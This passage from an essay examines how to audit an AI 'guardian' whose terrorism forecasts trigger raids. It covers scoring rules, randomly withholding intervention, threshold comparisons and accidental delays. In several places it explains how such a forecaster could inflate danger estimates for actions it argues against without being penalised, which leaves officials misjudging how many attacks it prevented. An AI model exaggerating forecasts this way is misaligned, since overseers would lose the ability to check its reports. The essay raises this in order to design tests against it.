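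In the example of the group that a raid would enrage, suppose the official does what the forecasts favor 95% of the time and the opposite 5% of the time. A score from the unlikely action is then multiplied by 20. On average, the forecaster is penalized in full for its errors on both forecasts, regardless of which action is more likely. Honest forecasts have an expected total penalty of 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.30, and claiming 0.95 for inaction raises it to 0.72.

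In theory, the official can make the chance of taking the worse action as small as they like. But if that chance is one in a million, forecasts about the worse action will almost never be tested, and the rare scores they receive must be multiplied by a million. Hudson objects that such small chances require enormous amounts of data, and that people often can't commit themselves to taking a sufficiently bad action. A guardian's builders could write the lottery into its software. But if the forecaster expects officials to overrule the lottery whenever it spares a group they fear, it can again exaggerate the danger without risking a bad score.

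Chen and colleagues also consider paying one expert a share of the profit to recommend an action. The company can then always follow the advice and doesn't need a lottery. Rewarding a guardian for peace in the same way would give it a reason to recommend the right action, but the official would not learn how dangerous the group had been.

### Two other ways to reward honesty

Boeken and colleagues prove that even where a correct conditional forecast exists, essentially no ordinary scoring rule rewards it for every way the forecasts might be used. In their proof, a decision-maker takes the less predictable action when the forecasts are close to the truth and the more predictable one when they are not, so the forecaster scores better by being wrong. Builders therefore need either some knowledge of how officials will use the forecasts or a different kind of score.

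If officials always take the action with the best forecast result, the builders can reward the result and add a small bonus for accuracy. Say the forecaster gets 1 point if there is no attack and up to 0.2 points for accuracy. In the running example, an honest forecaster prompts the arrests and earns about 1.08 points on average, while one that talks the official out of the arrests earns at most 0.6. The bonus must be smaller than the difference the choice of action makes, so the builders need to know roughly how large that difference is.

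This score still doesn't test the forecast for inaction. A guardian that gave a 0.99 probability of an attack if nothing were done would get the same score as one that gave 0.6, because the official would make the arrests in both cases. The guardian could exaggerate every danger it acted against without lowering its score, and an official who relied on those figures would greatly overestimate how many attacks the guardian had prevented.

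The other approach is to grade only the forecaster's error. The incentive to steer events comes from the part of the expected Brier score that measures the event's uncertainty, *p*(1 − *p*). The builders can remove that part if they can estimate *p* from a batch of similar cases. Suppose the guardian forecasts a 0.9 probability of attack for each of 50 groups that it leaves alone, and 30 of them attack. The squared error is (0.6 − 0.9)² = 0.09, and Boeken and colleagues subtract a small correction for chance, which leaves 0.085. A forecast of 0.6 would have scored about zero.

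This method removes the incentive to steer toward predictable events, but it needs at least two cases of each action and cannot check forecasts for an action that is never taken. Hudson's competition between forecasters can reward honesty without a lottery, but if all the forecasters share a mistaken belief about inaction, they will agree and the mistake will go unnoticed.

### Leaving some groups alone at random

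The most direct test is *random withholding*, which means leaving a randomly chosen share of flagged cases without intervention. For example, 1,000 groups might each have a forecast 0.6 probability of attacking if left alone and 0.1 if the guardian acts. The guardian leaves 50 groups, chosen by lottery, alone and acts against the other 950. If the forecasts are right, about 30 of the 50 will attack, compared with about 5 if the guardian had acted against them.

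The lottery separates explanations that an auditor could not tell apart when the guardian acted every time:

| Chance if left alone | Chance if the guardian acts | Attacks by the 950 | Attacks by the 50 | Effect of the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 95 | 30 | 25 more attacks |
| 10% | 10% | 95 | 5 | none |
| 60% | 60% | 570 | 30 | none |
| 20% | 60% | 570 | 10 | 20 fewer attacks |

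With 30 attacks among 50 groups, the estimate of 0.6 has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 0.07, so the true figure is probably between 0.46 and 0.74. Halving the standard error would take 200 groups and about 100 extra attacks.

A rough answer takes a much smaller test. If the guardian left only ten groups alone, four or more of them would attack about 95% of the time if the forecast of 0.6 was right, but only about 1% of the time if the groups were false alarms with a 0.1 chance of attacking. The test would lead to about five extra attacks. It would show whether the guardian was chasing harmless people, but not whether the right forecast was 0.5 or 0.7.

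Withholding also helps with retraining. Boeken and colleagues show that if both actions keep happening and the forecast affects the event only through the action taken, a suitable model fitted to enough data is correct after a single round. Engineers would not have to wait for the province's yearly forecasts to settle.

Medical statisticians have already studied how many cases to withhold. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) discusses a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Aspirin lowers the risk but has slight risks of its own, so doctors use the score to decide who should take it. If engineers refitted the score to the treated women's records, they would underestimate the importance of the warning signs. The same would happen with the chemical purchases that a guardian had learned to act on. The proposed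 solution is to leave a random group of women unscored and update the score using only their records.

These women still receive the usual care. A guardian could similarly leave its 50 groups to the ordinary police. The test would then measure the risk under ordinary policing, which is probably the most important baseline for a government deciding how much to rely on a guardian.

If the random group is too small, the new score is inaccurate for everybody else, and if it is too large, many people go without a useful score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that with a good choice of size and timing, the total loss grows only as the population to the power of 2/3. A population 1,000 times larger would then have about 100 times the loss. If engineers never update the score, or update it on treated patients, the loss grows at least in proportion to the population.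 Withholding the score therefore helps most where there are many cases, which a guardian against terrorism may not have.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reject the seemingly simpler method of studying flagged cases that nobody happened to act on. People usually have a reason for not acting, as the detectives with the private informant illustrate. Even a proper lottery can go wrong if doctors who know the score well start guessing it for patients who have none. Separate teams for patients with and without scores would help, provided that staff don't carry their habits across. A guardian would also have to hide the lottery results from the groups it flags. Attackers who know only that one flagged group in twenty goes free still face a 95% chance of arrest, but that no longer holds if they know their own group will go free.

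### When is it acceptable to let attacks happen?

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues admit that withholding looks ethically questionable. But they argue that it limits the harm from poor predictions to a small group, whereas the alternatives spread that harm across the whole population, so refusing to withhold can be less ethical.

The argument is weaker for a guardian than for a hospital, because a patient can usually refuse to take part in a trial, but nobody can ask the future victims of 25 extra attacks for their consent. But the lottery leads to more deaths only if the guardian works. If its forecasts are false alarms, the lottery spares 50 harmless groups from arrest, and if its raids provoke people, the lottery prevents attacks. Until anyone knows which is true, a small lottery is easier to defend than arresting members of 1,000 groups based on untested forecasts. Once the first ten or twenty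 cases have shown that the arrests save lives, continuing the lottery at the same rate becomes very hard to justify, although groups change and the builders would eventually need fresh evidence.

None of this works for a single catastrophe. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues assume that the harm from leaving out one case is finite, and say that people must accept a worse score where even one omission is unacceptable. An engineered pandemic that could kill hundreds of millions of people is such a case. A single trial would also provide too little evidence to justify allowing a pandemic. If one forecast gives an attack a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.1, an attack would favor the first by only 6 to 1.

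### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

If the guardian acts whenever its forecast exceeds 0.5, auditors can compare groups just above and just below that threshold, as researchers did with Wisconsin's dropout warnings. The test doesn't require withholding intervention from any group. The threshold must apply to the forecast of what happens if the guardian does nothing, and somebody must store every forecast as it stood when the guardian decided.

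*Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2025) explains the method with a study of whether the dye used in certain chest scans harms the kidneys. Doctors usually ordered the scan when a blood test result was above a cutoff. Patients above the cutoff were about ten years older on average than those below it, but the difference was much smaller near the cutoff. Not every doctor followed the rule, so the researchers divided the change in kidney function at the cutoff by the change in the chance of a scan. Auditors could do the same if officials approved only some of a guardian's raids.

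The study covered 156,028 patients, but its estimate was still imprecise. The estimated effect on a common measure of kidney function was −0.4, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.9 to 4.0. Only patients near the cutoff contribute much information, and a guardian would have far fewer cases.

The comparison also applies only near the threshold. It could show what raids do to groups with a 0.5 chance of attacking, but the official will care most about groups at 0.9. Enemies who learned the threshold could stay just under it, so the groups below it would include the cleverest ones. A pile-up of groups just below 0.5 would be a warning sign, but as Cattaneo and Titiunik point out, passing such checks doesn't prove that the comparison is fair.

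The method has already worked on something close to a guardian, the algorithm that helped the American military choose where to bomb in Vietnam. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2018) also compares neighboring military regions whose commanders followed different strategies, and finds that the region relying on overwhelming firepower plausibly had more insurgent attacks as a result. Comparing neighboring regions can capture some effects of a whole policy that would be missed by comparing single raids, but the regions may differ in other ways.

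Repeated forecasts create a less obvious problem. Hait (2026), in *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, considers a hospital that scores each patient twice and sends an alert if either score crosses a line. Researchers might sort the patients by their highest score, since it shows whether there was ever an alert. But the patients just above the line are then not comparable to those just below it, because an alert after the first score changes the patient's care and so the second score. Some patients just above the line would have had a much higher second score without the alert. There are no such patients just below the line, because nobody there received an alert that could have lowered their second score.

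In one of Hait's examples, alerts lower some patients' later scores and raise others', perhaps because closer monitoring detects more problems. A true fall of four percentage points in the risk of harm then looks like a rise of one point. The usual check for a pile-up of scores at the line does not detect this error, and more data would not help. Hait shows that using the first score recovers the right answer if early and late treatment work equally well.

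A guardian would probably rescore its groups every day, and a raid would affect every later score, so auditors would have to compare scores carefully. If engineers also kept updating the model, the same group could be above the threshold in March and below it in April. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) suggests calculating what each patient's score would have been under the earlier models and thresholds. Auditors could do this for a guardian only if its builders kept every earlier model and threshold.

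### Accidental delays

Weather, illness and broken equipment sometimes stop a guardian from acting as planned. If the cause has nothing to do with the group, a delayed raid resembles one withheld briefly at random. The study of wind and drone strikes in Pakistan relied on such accidents. MHRC's *Killing to Multiply?* explains that the wind was measured in Miran Shah, a town in the tribal areas, whereas terrorists could attack anywhere in the country. This makes a direct effect of wind on the attacks less likely. Haddad, Hennicke and colleagues (2023), in *Comment on "Gone with the Wind"*, reproduced all the study's results. The calculations are therefore sound, though the assumption that wind had no direct effect remains unproved.

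A week's delay also shows only what happens in that week. A group that the police raid on Friday instead of Monday may not have had time to attack, so its behavior is little evidence of what it would have done if the police had never come.

The guardian could deliberately create delays that help test its forecasts. If the police can raid only 20 of 100 flagged groups each week, they could choose the order by lot and compare the groups already raided with those still waiting. They would still carry out 20 raids a week, but they would give up the chance to raid the most dangerous groups first. Drawing lots only among groups with similar forecasts could reduce this drawback.

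### Short forecasts and smaller harms

A forecast can come true or fail before anyone has time to react to it. Boeken and colleagues mention a 2021 study of Covid-19 forecasts in Germany and Poland that was limited to short-term forecasts so that new public health measures would have little effect on the numbers. This makes sense for an epidemic because many of next week's patients are already infected.

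A guardian could similarly forecast whether a group will buy a certain chemical or rent a warehouse within three days, and keep the forecast secret until then. Such steps are much more common than attacks, so the guardian could build up a real record of forecasting them. But even if it correctly gave a group a 90% chance of buying the chemical, it might still be badly wrong about whether people who buy it go on to attack. The guardian would normally intervene at that last step, so that part of the forecast would remain untested.

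Builders could instead have a guardian randomly withhold intervention for harms that people can recover from. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues think holdout sets are easier to accept for conditions such as tooth decay, where ordinary care is often adequate and a missed case does little damage. A guardian could forecast credit card fraud or attacks on unimportant websites, not intervene in a random 5% of cases, and compensate the victims. Within a few months it might have thousands of tested forecasts of what happens with and without intervention.

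Good results would show that the guardian can distinguish the effect of acting from the danger in at least one field. Bad results would be a strong reason not to trust it with arrests. But fraudsters want money and usually move on when a bank blocks them. A guardian could predict their reactions almost perfectly and still fail to predict whether a rival government would give up or start a war if its AI project were sabotaged.
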